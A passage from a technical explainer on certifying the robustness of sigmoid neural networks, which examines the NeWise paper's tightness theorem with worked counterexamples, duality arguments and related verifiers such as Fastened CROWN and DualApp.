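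Suppose a small network has inputs x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1] and two sigmoid neurons that receive z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. Both pre-activation intervals are [−2, 2]. The correct class has score 3σ(z₁) + 0.5, and its rival has score 2σ(z₂). This network satisfies both conditions of Theorem 2. The exact score ranges are [0.858, 3.142] for the correct class and [0.238, 1.762] for the rival. Because these ranges overlap, comparing them does not prove that the correct class always scores higher.

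If the verifier treats the margin as one output, the end-exact lines give

margin ≥ 3(0.105z₁ + 0.329) − 2(0.105z₂ + 0.671) + 0.5 = 0.21x₂ + 0.145,

which is −0.065 at x₂ = −1. The minimal-area lines give 0.408x₂ + 0.86, which is never below 0.452.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| Exact score ranges, subtracted | −0.904 |
| Margin as one output, end-exact lines | −0.065 |
| Margin as one output, minimal-area lines | 0.452 |
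| True minimum | 0.507 |

The theorem covers this kind of network, yet the end-exact lines fail to prove its robustness, while the minimal-area lines prove it easily. The failure comes from the same alignment the theorem relies on, in which all neurons are at their low ends together. A lower bound on the margin uses the upper line of the rival's neuron. At the low end, the end-exact upper line is 0.342 too high, whereas the minimal-area upper line is exact.

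The non-negativity of the last layer gives no information about margins. Adding the same number to all the weights leaving a given hidden neuron changes every score by the same amount, so no margin changes. With large enough numbers, this makes any classifier's last layer non-negative. The separate score ranges can widen as the numbers grow, although the network is exactly as robust as before.

It is unclear which of the two checks NeWise performs, because the paper's general description and its main worked example differ. The general description compares a lower bound on the correct score with an upper bound on the rival's. The proof that network-wise tightness leads to better verification likewise compares the minimum of one score with the maximum of the other. The worked example instead bounds the difference between the scores directly. Its scores are 2x₃ + 2x₄ and 3x₃ − 5x₄, where x₃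 and x₄ are two sigmoid activations, and the paper reports a lower bound of 0.177 on the difference. With the printed lines, the first score is at least 0.900 and the second at most 1.405, so subtracting the bounds gives −0.505. Getting 0.177 requires simplifying the difference to −x₃ + 7x₄ before substituting the lines.

If the tool bounds the scores separately, the theorem covers its check, and no other lines can certify a larger radius by that check. But interval arithmetic would certify the same radius, and treating the margin as one output may certify a much larger one. If the tool bounds the margin directly, the theorem guarantees exact intervals in the hidden layers but not the largest certifiable radius. Any method can get those intervals by running the network twice, and a verifier could then choose its lines solely to tighten the bounds on the margin.

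The later paper *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022), which introduces the rival tool Ti-Lin, repeats the theorem's claim without qualification, describing NeWise as the tightest technique for non-negative networks. This is true for score ranges, where interval arithmetic is equally tight, but it is not true in general for margins, as the small network above shows.

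### Experiments on non-negative networks

Zhang and colleagues trained networks with non-negative weights on the image datasets MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. They reimplemented DeepCert, VeriNet and RobustVerifier in Python alongside NeWise. For each network, they computed certified radii for the images it classified correctly among the first 100 test images.

NeWise had the largest average radius on all 22 sigmoid networks in the main comparison. Its biggest gain was 96.22 percent over RobustVerifier, on a four-layer Fashion MNIST network where RobustVerifier's average radius was 0.0159 and NeWise's was 0.0312. RobustVerifier was the weakest competitor on that network, and the gain over VeriNet there was 60.62 percent. The median gain over VeriNet across the 22 networks was about 15 percent, and the gain on the two CIFAR-10 convolutional networks was around 3 percent. An appendix extends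 the comparison to 27 sigmoid, 30 tanh and 32 arctan networks, and NeWise had the largest average radius on all of them.

The abstract gives a larger improvement in certified bounds, up to 251.28 percent. That number comes from the paper's table for tanh networks, which lists only standard deviations. On a three-layer MNIST network with 700 neurons per layer, the standard deviation of the radii was 0.0027 with NeWise and 0.0008 with DeepCert. The average radius on that network rose by 170.99 percent, from 0.0016 to 0.0044. The largest gain in average radius in the tanh results was 207.77 percent, over RobustVerifier.

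The standard deviation of the radii is a poor measure of how much a verifier proves, though the paper treats a larger one as a merit, a sign that the method is more sensitive to differences between images. Tripling every radius would also triple the standard deviation, so part of the increase follows from the higher average. The rest comes from uneven gains across images.

The averages are impressive enough without it, and the advantage is consistent across architectures and activation functions. The paper describes the results as strong independent validation of Theorem 2, but it is less clear what they establish. If the tool compared separate scores, NeWise had to win or tie, so the experiments check the code more than the mathematics. If it bounded margins directly, the wins are an empirical finding that the theorem does not predict. The experiments did not include interval arithmetic,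 whose horizontal lines are also exact at the ends. Including it would have shown how much of the gain came from the slopes of the lines and how much from that exactness.

### What non-negative weights cost, and who uses them

These networks reached test accuracies of around 0.9 on MNIST, 0.85 on Fashion MNIST and 0.4 on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 0.1 on each. Elsewhere in the paper, networks without the non-negativity constraint reach up to 0.99. A classifier that gets six in ten pictures wrong has little use, however precisely one can verify it. Mao and colleagues also note that non-negative weights significantly reduce what a network can express.

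Zhang and colleagues mostly cite other kinds of applications, chiefly malware and spam detection. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) explain why the constraint helps there in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*. A malware author can easily add harmless content to a file but can't easily remove the parts that make it work. If all features and weights are non-negative, added content can only raise the malware score. In their experiments, the constraint reduced successful evasions to almost zero for malware and exactly zero for spam.

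The loss of accuracy from requiring non-negative weights can be tolerable. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) reports a malware classifier with only non-negative weights that wrongly flagged 0.75 percent of harmless files and missed 6.29 percent of malicious ones.

Such a detector has a single score and a fixed threshold, so there is no rival score to subtract. Exact output ranges therefore settle the question, and Theorem 2 applies in full if the activations are sigmoid-like. Verification also becomes very easy, because the lowest possible score over a box of inputs is the network's output at one known corner. If an attacker can only add features, the lowest score is that of the original file.

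The difficulty returns with several classes. Fleshman and colleagues note that a non-negative network ending in softmax, the usual function for turning scores into probabilities, has an equivalent network without the constraint, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. They therefore saw little reason to expect the constraint to offer any protection. For image classification, they replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class and retrained only the final layers with non-negative weights, which reduced accuracy only slightly. They found that the resulting network was somewhat more resistant to attacks that aim for a confident wrong answer.

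## The final certified bound as the measure of tightness

The area criterion and the end-exact criterion both ignore the weights that come after the neuron. Network-wise tightness takes them into account, and the NeWise paper by Zhang and colleagues defines it formally in Definition 3.

Fix a box of inputs. A choice of valid lines for every neuron gives, after back-substitution, a linear lower bound L_s(x) and a linear upper bound U_s(x) on each output s. Let L̂_s and Û_s be the bounds from any other choice of lines. The first choice is network-wise tightest if, for every output s,

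min L_s(x) ≥ min L̂_s(x) and max U_s(x) ≤ max Û_s(x),

where x ranges over the box. The same inequalities can compare two particular sets of lines. One set is network-wise tighter than another if it does at least as well on every output in both directions.

A slower solver would not change this ranking, because back-substitution already computes the best bound that the lines allow. Lyu and colleagues prove that it does for verifiers that use the same lines for every bound.

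Theorem 1 of the NeWise paper links the definition to robustness: network-wise tighter lines never certify less. Suppose the looser lines prove that the correct class c always beats a rival t, because the lowest certified score of c exceeds the highest certified score of t. For the tighter lines,

min L_c ≥ min L̂_c > max Û_t ≥ max U_t,

so they prove it too. The theorem is worded more strongly, as "always produces more precise" results, but the outer inequalities allow ties. It is close to a restatement of the definition. Still, neither neuron-wise criterion has even this property, as a network with two neurons shows.

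### A network where smaller area loses the proof

The network is the worked example of Zhang and colleagues from the previous section, with scores 2x₃ + 2x₄ and 3x₃ − 5x₄ and margin 7x₄ − x₃. The inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], and the two hidden neurons are x₃ = σ(x₁ + x₂) and x₄ = σ(x₁ − x₂), with σ the sigmoid. Both pre-activation intervals are [−2, 2], where the two criteria pick these lines:

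| | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal area | 0.204z + 0.473 | 0.204z + 0.527 |
| End-exact | 0.105z + 0.329 | 0.105z + 0.671 |

By the sign rule, a lower bound on the margin uses the lower line for x₄ and the upper line for x₃. Carrying more decimals than the table shows, back-substitution gives

- minimal area: margin ≥ 1.2243x₁ − 1.6324x₂ + 2.7815
- end-exact: margin ≥ 0.6300x₁ − 0.8400x₂ + 1.6335

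Both right-hand sides are smallest at x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1, where the first is −0.075 and the second is 0.164. Only the end-exact lines, not the minimal-area lines, prove the network robust.

The paper prints −0.079 and 0.177 instead. Truncating the coefficients to three decimals reproduces both numbers. In the second case, the truncated line 0.104z + 0.329 is not a valid lower bound, because at z = −2 it equals 0.121, slightly above the sigmoid's value of 0.119. The conclusion still holds, since the correct bound is also positive.

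The true margin always rises with x₁ and falls with x₂, so it is lowest at the same input, where it equals 7σ(−2) − σ(0) = 0.334. At that input, x₄'s neuron receives −2, the left end of its interval, and x₃'s neuron receives 0, the midpoint of its interval. Each certified bound is therefore below 0.334 by seven times the gap between σ and its lower linear bound at −2, plus the gap between σ and its upper linear bound at 0.

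| Lower line for x₄ | Upper line for x₃ | Loss from x₄ | Loss from x₃ | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimal area | minimal area | 0.382 | 0.027 | −0.075 |
| end-exact | end-exact | 0 | 0.171 | 0.164 |
| end-exact | minimal area | 0 | 0.027 | 0.307 |
| minimal area | end-exact | 0.382 | 0.171 | −0.219 |

The minimal-area line is only 0.055 below the curve at −2, but the weight of 7 turns this into most of the loss. The best bound comes from mixing the criteria, with the end-exact line for x₄ and the minimal-area line for x₃. Zhang and colleagues report the same optimum, 0.307. (No choice of single lines recovers the last 0.027.)

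A different weight would have changed which pair of lines gives the higher bound. For a margin of a·x₄ − x₃ with a ≥ 1, the end-exact pair gives the higher bound only if a is above about 2.6. The toy network from the first section has the same two intervals and the margin 3σ(z₁) − 2σ(z₂) + 1, with a weight ratio of 1.5. Its certified bound is 0.139 with the minimal-area lines (0.136 with the outward rounding used earlier) and only 0.016 with the end-exact lines.

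The appendix to the NeWise paper has a second counterexample, with arctan activations, x₁ in [−2, −1] and x₂ in [−1, 0]. Zhang and colleagues compare two sets of lines that differ only in the lower lines. The set whose lower lines are closer to the curve bounds the margin by [−2.614, −1.572], and the other set gives the narrower range [−2.496, −1.572]. The first set's lower lines must be closer overall but not at every point, since in a network with one hidden layer, lines that are closer at every point never give a worse bound. Both ranges are entirely negative, so the rival class wins for every input and the verdict is the same with either set.

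### The best lines for one hidden layer

In the two-neuron example, it was easy to see which lines to mix because the worst input stayed the same. A general rule has to allow for the worst input changing when the lines change.

Write the margin of a network with one hidden layer as

M(x) = c₀ + Σ cᵣσ(zᵣ), where each zᵣ is a linear function of x.

By the sign rule, only one line per neuron affects the lower bound on M. Call it hᵣ. The verifier wants the lines that maximise

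B(h) = min over x of [c₀ + Σ cᵣhᵣ(zᵣ)].

Let eᵣ be the envelope on the same side as hᵣ, and let E(x) = c₀ + Σ cᵣeᵣ(zᵣ) be the margin with every activation replaced by its envelope. No valid line is closer to the curve than the envelope, so cᵣhᵣ(zᵣ) ≤ cᵣeᵣ(zᵣ) for every x. Therefore B(h) ≤ min E(x) for any choice of valid lines.

The best lines reach this limit. The problem has the form of a game in which the verifier picks the lines to make the expression in square brackets large, and an adversary picks x to make it small. For fixed lines, the expression is linear in x. For a fixed x, it is linear in the slopes and intercepts of the lines. The average of two valid lines is also valid, so the permitted slopes and intercepts form a convex set, and the box is convex, closed and bounded. Under these conditions the minimax theorem of game theory says that the order of play makes no difference:

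max over h of min over x = min over x of max over h.

On the right-hand side, x comes first. The verifier can then pick, for each neuron, a line that touches the envelope at exactly the value zᵣ this x produces. The inner maximum is therefore E(x), and

best certified bound = min over x of E(x).

Let x* be an input that minimises E. A line that does not touch its envelope at zᵣ(x*) makes B(h) lower than E(x*), so every line in an optimal set must touch its envelope there. For S-shaped functions, this condition determines the undominated line, because the envelopes have no corners and only one undominated line passes through each point. The lower envelope of a ReLU has a corner at 0, so the condition does not determine the slope if zᵣ(x*) is 0.

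In the example of Zhang and colleagues, x* is (−1, 1). At −2 the lower envelope is the sigmoid, and the undominated line touching it there is the endpoint tangent. The point 0 lies on the straight part of the upper envelope, where only the steep line touches it. The rule returns the mixture from the table and the bound 7 × 0.1192 − 0.5273 = 0.307.

The toy network is more interesting, because copying that mixture would not work. With the end-exact lower line for the first neuron and the steep upper line for the second, the worst input jumps from (−1, −1) to (1, −1), and the bound is 0.117, less than the minimal-area lines give. Minimising E puts x* at about (−0.64, −1), on an edge of the box and not at a corner. The neurons then receive z₁ ≈ −1.64 and z₂ ≈ 0.36. The best lower line for the first neuron is thus the tangent at −1.64, with slope 0.136, and the best upper line for the second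 is the steep one. Back-substitution gives

margin ≥ 0.816x₂ + 1.102.

The x₁ terms cancel because 3 × 0.136 = 2 × 0.204, so the bound does not depend on x₁. It equals 0.286, about twice the bound from the minimal-area lines, and the true minimum is 0.302.

| Lines for the toy network | Tangent point of the lower line | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| End-exact | −2 | 0.016 |
| Mixture copied from the first example | −2 | 0.117 |
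| Minimal area | −0.917 | 0.139 |
| Best | −1.64 | 0.286 |

Neither criterion gives the tangent at −1.64. Both depend only on l and u, which are the same here as in the first example, but the best tangent point depends on the outgoing weights of both neurons. Each neuron's best line is optimal for the weighted average from earlier that puts all its weight at zᵣ(x*), and finding x* requires the whole network.

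The rule also explains the case of non-negative weights. If every neuron reaches its minimum at the same corner of the box, that corner minimises E for every output, and the best lower lines are exact at l. When Zhang and colleagues make the weights in their example non-negative, their search for the best lines returns the end-exact lines.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, study the envelope problem for networks of any depth. They call it the optimal layer-wise convex relaxation, and specify that "optimal" refers to each activation layer separately, not to the whole network. They prove in their first theorem that this problem has the same value as its Lagrangian dual, which replaces the constraints with penalties weighted by multipliers. The theorem requires envelopes of bounded slope, which sigmoid and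 tanh have. With one hidden layer, the dual has one free multiplier per neuron, equal up to sign to the neuron's outgoing weight times the slope of its line. Solving the dual is then equivalent to choosing the lines, and the theorem gives another way to derive the minimax result.

### Searching for the tangent points

Finding the best lines for one hidden layer is a convex problem, whether one optimises over the lines or over the inputs. As a function of the input, E is convex because it adds convex lower envelopes with positive coefficients and concave upper envelopes with negative ones. Any local minimum of E over the input box is therefore a global minimum. An approximate x* still gives a sound proof if the verifier builds the lines from it and certifies the bound with those lines. The value of E at an approximate minimiser cannot serve as the bound itself because it is slightly too high.

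The bound is a concave function of the lines' slopes, so every local maximum is a global maximum. Kern and colleagues showed that slopes outside the envelope's range are never needed, which keeps the search region small.

Zhang and colleagues search from the side of the lines. Their Algorithm 1, which borrows its gradient search from Lyu and colleagues' *Fastened CROWN*, handles one output bound at a time:

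1. Compute the interval [l, u] of each neuron.
2. If the chord is a valid line on one side, fix it there and let the tangent point on the other side vary over [l, u].
3. If the chord is valid on neither side, let both tangent points vary over their undominated ranges.
4. Start from random tangent points.
5. Compute the certified bound and its gradient with respect to the tangent points, move them a step in the direction that improves the bound, and keep the new lines if they do improve it. Repeat for a preset number of rounds.

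The variables are tangent points rather than slopes. On each side of the inflection point, the slope either only increases or only decreases as the tangent point moves, so each determines the other. Using tangent points therefore adds no spurious local maxima, and in principle the random start does not worsen the result.

The bound has creases where the worst input jumps from one corner of the box to another, and the best lines can lie exactly on a crease. This happens in the toy network, where the coefficient of x₁ is zero at the optimum and changes sign on either side of it. Gradient steps tend to overshoot such a point, so a search with a fixed number of rounds may stop slightly short of the optimum. The bound is sound wherever the search stops, provided that the tangents are valid.

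Zhang and colleagues tested Algorithm 1 on 40 networks with mixed weights and one hidden layer. The networks covered 20 architectures, each with sigmoid and with tanh activations, and were trained on MNIST or Fashion MNIST. Half were fully connected, with 50 to 250 hidden neurons, and half were convolutional, with one to five filters. Algorithm 1 had a larger average certified radius than DeepCert, VeriNet and RobustVerifier on all 40 networks. Its gain over DeepCert ranged from 15 to 71 percent, with a median of about 29 percent, and its gains over VeriNet were similar.

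These averages are in the appendix. The main text tabulates only standard deviations, for the 20 sigmoid networks, and bases its claim of "up to 160.66% improvement" on them. That number has the same weakness as the 251.28 percent for non-negative networks. The 160.66 percent comes from a comparison with RobustVerifier on a convolutional MNIST network with a single filter, where the average radius rose from 0.0428 to 0.0706, or 65 percent. Across all 40 networks, the largest gain in average radius over any competitor was 77 percent.

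The two tables also give different results for Algorithm 1. For the single-filter network, the standard deviation of its radii is 0.0358 in the main text and 0.0306 in the appendix, while the competitors' figures are identical in both. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The tables may come from separate runs with different random starts. If so, at least one run had not converged, since the optimum does not depend on the start.

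None of this casts much doubt on the direction of the result. Given the same check, a search that reaches the optimum can't certify a smaller radius than a fixed rule, so the experiments measure the size of the gap. A median gap of 29 percent is large for networks this small. The comparison leaves out the paper's own end-exact lines, so it doesn't show how close they come to the optimum.

The search took between 0.27 and 2.93 seconds per image, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 seconds for the fixed rules. It was slowest on the convolutional networks with the most filters, where it took up to about 30 times as long as a fixed rule.

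### One set of lines for every output

Definition 3 requires a single set of lines that is best for all outputs at once, but such a set may not exist. Suppose the two-neuron network also had the output −x₃. Certifying its true minimum of −0.881 requires an upper line for x₃ that is exact at z = 2, such as the endpoint tangent. The steep line gives only −0.935. But the best bound on the margin 7x₄ − x₃ requires the steep line, and the endpoint tangent lowers that bound from 0.307 to 0.164, so no single upper line for x₃ is best for both.

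The example doesn't need the extra output, because the best bounds on its two class scores already use different lower lines for x₄. By the minimax rule, the best lower bound on the correct score, 2x₃ + 2x₄, uses the tangent at −1. The best upper bound on the rival score, 3x₃ − 5x₄, uses the tangent at about −1.79. So the network that Zhang and colleagues use to illustrate the definition has no network-wise tightest set of lines.

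| Certified quantity | Minimal area | End-exact | Best lines for that quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value of 2x₃ + 2x₄ | 1.075 | 0.897 | 1.076 |
| Highest value of 3x₃ − 5x₄ | 1.259 | 1.416 | 0.995 |
| Lowest value of the margin | −0.075 | 0.164 | 0.307 |

Zhang and colleagues write that the end-exact lines give tighter ranges for both scores than the minimal-area lines do. The first two rows contradict this. With the weights in their figure, the minimal-area lines give the tighter bound on each score, and by symmetry the same holds for the other end of each range. The minimal-area lines are therefore network-wise tighter under Definition 3, applied to the two scores, yet they fail to prove a positive margin, while the end-exact lines succeed.

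Theorem 1 is correct, but it covers only a verifier that bounds the two scores separately and compares them. With that check, neither set of lines proves anything in the worked example. If the verifier bounds the margin directly, as the example does, the definition of network-wise tightness has to include the margins among the outputs. Otherwise, lines that are tighter by that definition can certify less, which is the defect that network-wise tightness was meant to remove.

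A classifier with ten classes has nine margins, and each may have its own worst input, so measuring margins doesn't remove the conflict. The simplest solution is to stop sharing one set of lines across all bounds. Lyu and colleagues argue that a verifier doesn't need to share them, because each line is valid on its own and each target neuron can use whichever lines suit it best. Algorithm 1 also works this way, because its objective is one bound on one output. In a network with one hidden layer, the two bounds on a single output don't conflict, because the lower bound uses one line of each neuron and the upper bound uses the other. The paper can therefore report a best range of [0.307, 5.693] for the margin from one set of lines.

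The gain can determine whether the verifier proves robustness. Suppose the verifier compares separate score bounds in the two-neuron network. If both bounds must share one lower line for x₄, the best shared line has its tangent point near −1.55, and the correct score's lower bound is still about 0.013 below the rival's upper bound. If each bound has its own line, the correct score is at least 1.076 and the rival's is at most 0.995, so the verifier proves the network robust even with this weaker check.

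"Tightest" is thus best understood relative to a particular bound. For one hidden layer, every bound has a best set of lines, which a convex search can find. Each bound needs its own search, but the extra computation is modest when optimising only the output bounds.

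## Why several hidden layers make the best choice hard to compute

With one hidden layer, the input box determines every pre-activation interval exactly, and each neuron's slope affects the certified bound separately. In a deeper network, the slopes of successive layers multiply, and the linear bounds chosen in early layers determine the intervals, no longer exact, on which later bounds must hold.

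### Slopes multiply

Take a network with two hidden layers. Its first-layer sums are zᵣ = Σᵢ vᵣᵢxᵢ plus a bias, its second-layer sums are yⱼ = Σᵣ wⱼᵣσ(zᵣ) + bⱼ, and its margin is c₀ + Σⱼ cⱼσ(yⱼ). Back-substitution replaces each σ(yⱼ) with a line mⱼyⱼ + tⱼ, chosen by the sign of cⱼ. Each first-layer activation σ(zᵣ) then has the collected coefficient

aᵣ = Σⱼ cⱼmⱼwⱼᵣ.

The sign of aᵣ decides whether σ(zᵣ) contributes its upper or its lower line. If that line is sᵣzᵣ + qᵣ, the lower bound on the margin is

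c₀ + Σⱼ cⱼ(mⱼbⱼ + tⱼ) + Σᵣ aᵣ(sᵣzᵣ + qᵣ),

and the coefficient of the input xᵢ in it is

Σᵣ Σⱼ cⱼ · mⱼ · wⱼᵣ · sᵣ · vᵣᵢ.

Each path from an input to the margin multiplies one slope per hidden layer, so a network with ten hidden layers involves products of ten slopes. Salman and colleagues write out the same recursion for any depth.

A product of two slopes is neither convex nor concave. Between (0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2), the product at the midpoint is 0.0225, below the average of the products at the two ends, 0.025. Between (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1), the midpoint product is again 0.0225, which is above the average at the ends, 0.02. The search for the best lines in the previous section relied on the bound being concave in the slopes, which is no longer true here. A change in mⱼ can also flip the sign of aᵣ, which swaps the first-layer neuron's upper line for its lower one.

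### Every hidden neuron becomes a target

To draw lines for a second-layer neuron, the verifier first needs its interval, and each end of that interval is a certified bound in its own right. The two small networks from earlier sections have the same first layer, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ on [−2, 2], so their margins can serve as two neurons of a second hidden layer:

- y₁ = 3σ(z₁) − 2σ(z₂) + 1
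- y₂ = 7σ(z₂) − σ(z₁)

The upper bound on y₁ and the lower bound on y₂ both use the upper line of σ(z₁) and the lower line of σ(z₂), but the best choice of each line differs between the two bounds. For the upper bound on y₁, the best upper line is the tangent at 1.64 and the best lower line is the steep one, which touches the curve at −0.917. For the lower bound on y₂, the best upper line is the steep one and the best lower line is the tangent at −2.

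| First-layer lines | Upper bound on y₁ | Lower bound on y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the upper bound on y₁ | 2.714 | −0.162 |
| Best for the lower bound on y₂ | 3.148 | 0.307 |
| True value | 2.698 | 0.334 |

Either choice makes the other neuron's interval wider than necessary. With one hidden layer, such conflicts arise between a few outputs. A network with six hidden layers of 500 neurons has 5,000 interval endpoints after the first layer, and each may be tightest with a different choice of lines in the earlier layers.

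### What the non-convexity claims cover

Lyu and colleagues state, with a proof in their appendix, that finding the lines that best bound a single neuron is generally a non-convex problem when the network has more than two layers (two or more hidden layers, if the output layer counts as a layer). The products of slopes are enough to cause this, even if the verifier has already fixed all the earlier intervals.

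In the NeWise paper, Zhang and colleagues cite this result and call the whole-network problem impractical to solve because the lines chosen for one hidden layer constrain the input intervals of the next. They add that one cannot work through the layers separately, because the objective concerns the whole network, and that they know of no efficient algorithm or tool for the problem.

Two separate obstacles make the best choice hard to compute. The slopes are multiplied together, even when every interval is fixed, and the intervals shift as the lines change. A change of variables removes the multiplication of slopes.

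### With fixed intervals, the problem is convex in other variables

Once every neuron has a fixed interval, we can relax the network by letting each activation take any value between its lower and upper envelopes, as long as the weighted sums stay inside their intervals. Minimising the margin over this relaxed network is a convex programme, because the lower envelopes are convex, the upper envelopes are concave and everything else is linear. Let P be its minimum.

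No set of valid lines can certify a margin greater than P. Valid lines lie outside the envelopes, so the inequality that back-substitution produces holds at every feasible point of the programme, including the one where the margin equals P.

Lagrangian duality shows that lines can also reach P. For each second-layer neuron, pick any number νⱼ, its multiplier, and let

Kⱼ = min over y in [lⱼ, uⱼ] of [cⱼσ(y) − νⱼy].

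Then cⱼσ(y) ≥ νⱼy + Kⱼ throughout the interval. Dividing by cⱼ gives a valid line of slope νⱼ/cⱼ, shifted as close to the curve as possible. The line is a lower bound if cⱼ is positive and an upper bound if cⱼ is negative, as the sign rule requires. Choosing the multiplier is therefore the same as choosing the slope.

The first layer works the same way. The collected coefficient is aᵣ = Σⱼ νⱼwⱼᵣ, and a multiplier κᵣ gives a line of slope κᵣ/aᵣ. The certified bound becomes

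D(ν, κ) = c₀ + Σⱼ (Kⱼ + νⱼbⱼ) + Σᵣ min over z of [aᵣσ(z) − κᵣz] + min over x of Σᵣ κᵣzᵣ(x),

where z ranges over the neuron's interval and x over the input box. Each term is either linear in the multipliers or a minimum of functions that are linear in them, so D is concave. The products have disappeared because κᵣ stands for the whole product aᵣsᵣ.

We still need to show that the maximum of D equals P. The duality theorem of Salman and colleagues from the previous section proves this for networks of any depth. A lemma in their appendix shows that minima like Kⱼ are the same whether one uses the activation or its envelope, which makes D the dual of the envelope programme. Their theorem isn't stated in terms of choosing lines, but we can connect it to that choice by reading the multipliers as slopes, as with one hidden layer.

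The theorem requires only a convex input region and envelopes of bounded slope, which sigmoid, tanh and arctan all have. The intervals can be loose or tight, as long as they are specified in advance. The usual textbook proof would need a point that satisfies every inequality strictly (Slater's condition), and some networks have no such point. Salman and colleagues give the example of a ReLU neuron whose stated interval is [−1, 1] but whose sum can only be −1, where its upper and lower limits coincide, leaving no room between them. They avoid the condition by proving that small changes to the constraints lower the optimum by at most a fixed multiple of the size of the changes.

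Non-convexity in the slopes therefore creates no spurious local maxima as long as no collected coefficient aᵣ is zero. Small changes in the slopes then correspond to small changes in the multipliers, and vice versa, so a local maximum in the slopes is also a local maximum of D. Since D is concave, that maximum is global. Trouble can arise where some aᵣ is zero, because the slope of that neuron's line then has no effect on the bound and the gradient with respect to it is zero.

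### When a dominated line certifies more

The equality with P may also fail if a fixed interval is narrower than the lines in earlier layers imply. The convex programme then keeps every weighted sum inside its interval, but back-substitution, as noted earlier, may not.

Suppose the margin is 10σ(y₁) − 5.6. A careful search has found that y₁ lies in [0.286, 2.714], but to save time the final pass uses minimal-area lines in the first layer, which guarantee only that y₁ ≥ 0.139. The sigmoid is concave on [0.286, 2.714], so its chord is the only undominated lower line there. Extended down to 0.139, the chord gives a lower bound of −0.112 on the margin. The horizontal line at height σ(0.286) meets the chord at the left end of the interval and lies below it on the rest, so it is dominated. But it gives a lower bound of 0.110, so only the dominated line proves the property.

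Lyu and colleagues observed this effect. Kern and colleagues prove a lemma that rules out slopes beyond the envelope's range, but they compare lines only inside the interval, so the lemma doesn't exclude such cases. The dual allows any slope, including zero. It can even use the information in a narrow interval when the neuron's own coefficient is zero, which no line can do. Neither complication arises when the intervals are no narrower than the relaxation of the earlier layers already implies.

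### With free intervals, the bound can improve further

P is the best possible value only for the intervals that went into the programme. Better lines in early layers narrow those intervals and can thus raise P. The same margin, 10σ(y₁) − 5.6, shows the difference:

| Interval for y₁ | First-layer lines in the final pass | Certified margin |
|---|---|---|
| [0.139, 2.861], from minimal-area lines | Minimal area | −0.253 |
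| [0.139, 2.861], from minimal-area lines | Best | −0.031 |
| [0.286, 2.714], from the best lines | Best | 0.110 |
| True minimum | | 0.149 |

The second row is the value of the convex programme with the looser interval, so no choice of lines on that interval can prove the property. Recomputing the interval makes the proof succeed.

The duality argument no longer applies if the same set of lines must be used for the whole network. The envelopes change whenever the intervals do, and the table of conflicts above shows that tightening one interval may widen another. Zhang and colleagues formulated this problem, and their pessimism about it is reasonable.

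The problem is much easier if every bound may use its own lines, because the verifier can then handle the layers in order. It finds the best possible interval for every second-layer neuron, fixes those intervals, does the same for the third layer, and continues to the margin. Each step is a fixed-interval problem, which is convex. Narrowing an interval can never lower P, because the envelopes on a smaller interval are at least as close to the curve, so no other choice of single lines gives a better final bound. The best choice is still hard to compute because there are so many problems to solve.

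In the network with six hidden layers of 500 neurons, each interval end in the last hidden layer requires slopes for 2,500 earlier neurons, and that layer alone has 1,000 interval ends. Salman and colleagues followed this procedure for ReLU networks, solving a linear programme for each end of each interval. They needed a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes, and their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years.

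Fastened CROWN, the method of Lyu and colleagues, approximates the same procedure with gradient steps. For each neuron separately, it adjusts the lines in the earlier layers to improve that neuron's bounds. Their released code also has a faster mode that optimises a group of neurons in the same layer together. Larger groups save more time but give looser bounds, as expected when neurons share lines even though different lines would be best for each. The trained models that come with the code are small, and the deepest has ten layers of 20 neurons. Zhang and colleagues describe the method's scalability as rather limited, and note that in an earlier comparison it did not always certify larger radii than fixed rules did.

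Other verifiers let the intervals change during a single joint search, so Kern and colleagues recompute each neuron's range of useful slopes at every gradient step.

### DualApp: guessing the range a neuron really reaches

It takes less computation to keep a fixed rule for choosing the lines but give it better information. Wu and colleagues aim to fit each line to the values a neuron actually takes, not just to its overestimated interval. Loose lines and wide intervals worsen each other from layer to layer, which they call a dual effect.

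Their example is a network with two hidden layers of two sigmoid neurons each. They measure overestimation as the extra width of an interval relative to its true width:

| Neuron | Overestimation, end-exact lines | Overestimation, lines through the opposite ends |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, both neurons | 0% | 0% |
| Second layer | 14.66% and 21.47% | 13.70% and 17.30% |
| Outputs | 72.08% and 71.88% | 67.17% and 48.54% |

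The right-hand column uses the steep lines that CROWN, VeriNet and DeepCert all choose on [−2, 2]. The output ranges are about 50% to 75% too wide, even though the network is small and its first-layer intervals are exact.

Wu and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about nested intervals. For any lines valid on a wide interval, there are lines valid on a narrower one that are at least as close to the curve over the values the neuron reaches. This is true because a line valid on the wide interval is also valid on the narrow one, but the printed proof uses a different argument, which fails. It lowers the upper line by the difference between the activation's maxima on the two intervals. To show that the lowered line is valid, it assumes that the original line lies above the larger maximum everywhere, which a sloping line usually doesn't. The steep upper line on [−2, 2] is at 0.119 when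 z = −2, while the sigmoid's maximum on that interval is 0.881. For the interval [−1.5, 1.5], the proof lowers this line by σ(2) − σ(1.5) = 0.063, which puts it at 0.464 when z = 0, below the sigmoid's value of 0.5. The theorem itself establishes only that narrowing the interval doesn't make the best available lines looser.

A second theorem is more useful for choosing a line. If the activation is concave from the right end of the reached range onwards, the tangent at that end is at least as low, over the whole reached range, as the tangent at any point further right. For y₁, whose true range is about [0.302, 2.698], the tangent at 2.698 is lower than the tangent at 2.861 by 0.020 at the left end of the range and by less than 0.001 at the right. The theorem rules out tangent points that the neuron never reaches, but it doesn't determine which reached point is best.

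The tool DualApp puts this into practice with two intervals per neuron. The usual overestimated interval guarantees that the lines are valid. An underestimated interval, made up of values the neuron demonstrably takes, guides the tangent point. The rule for an upper line is:

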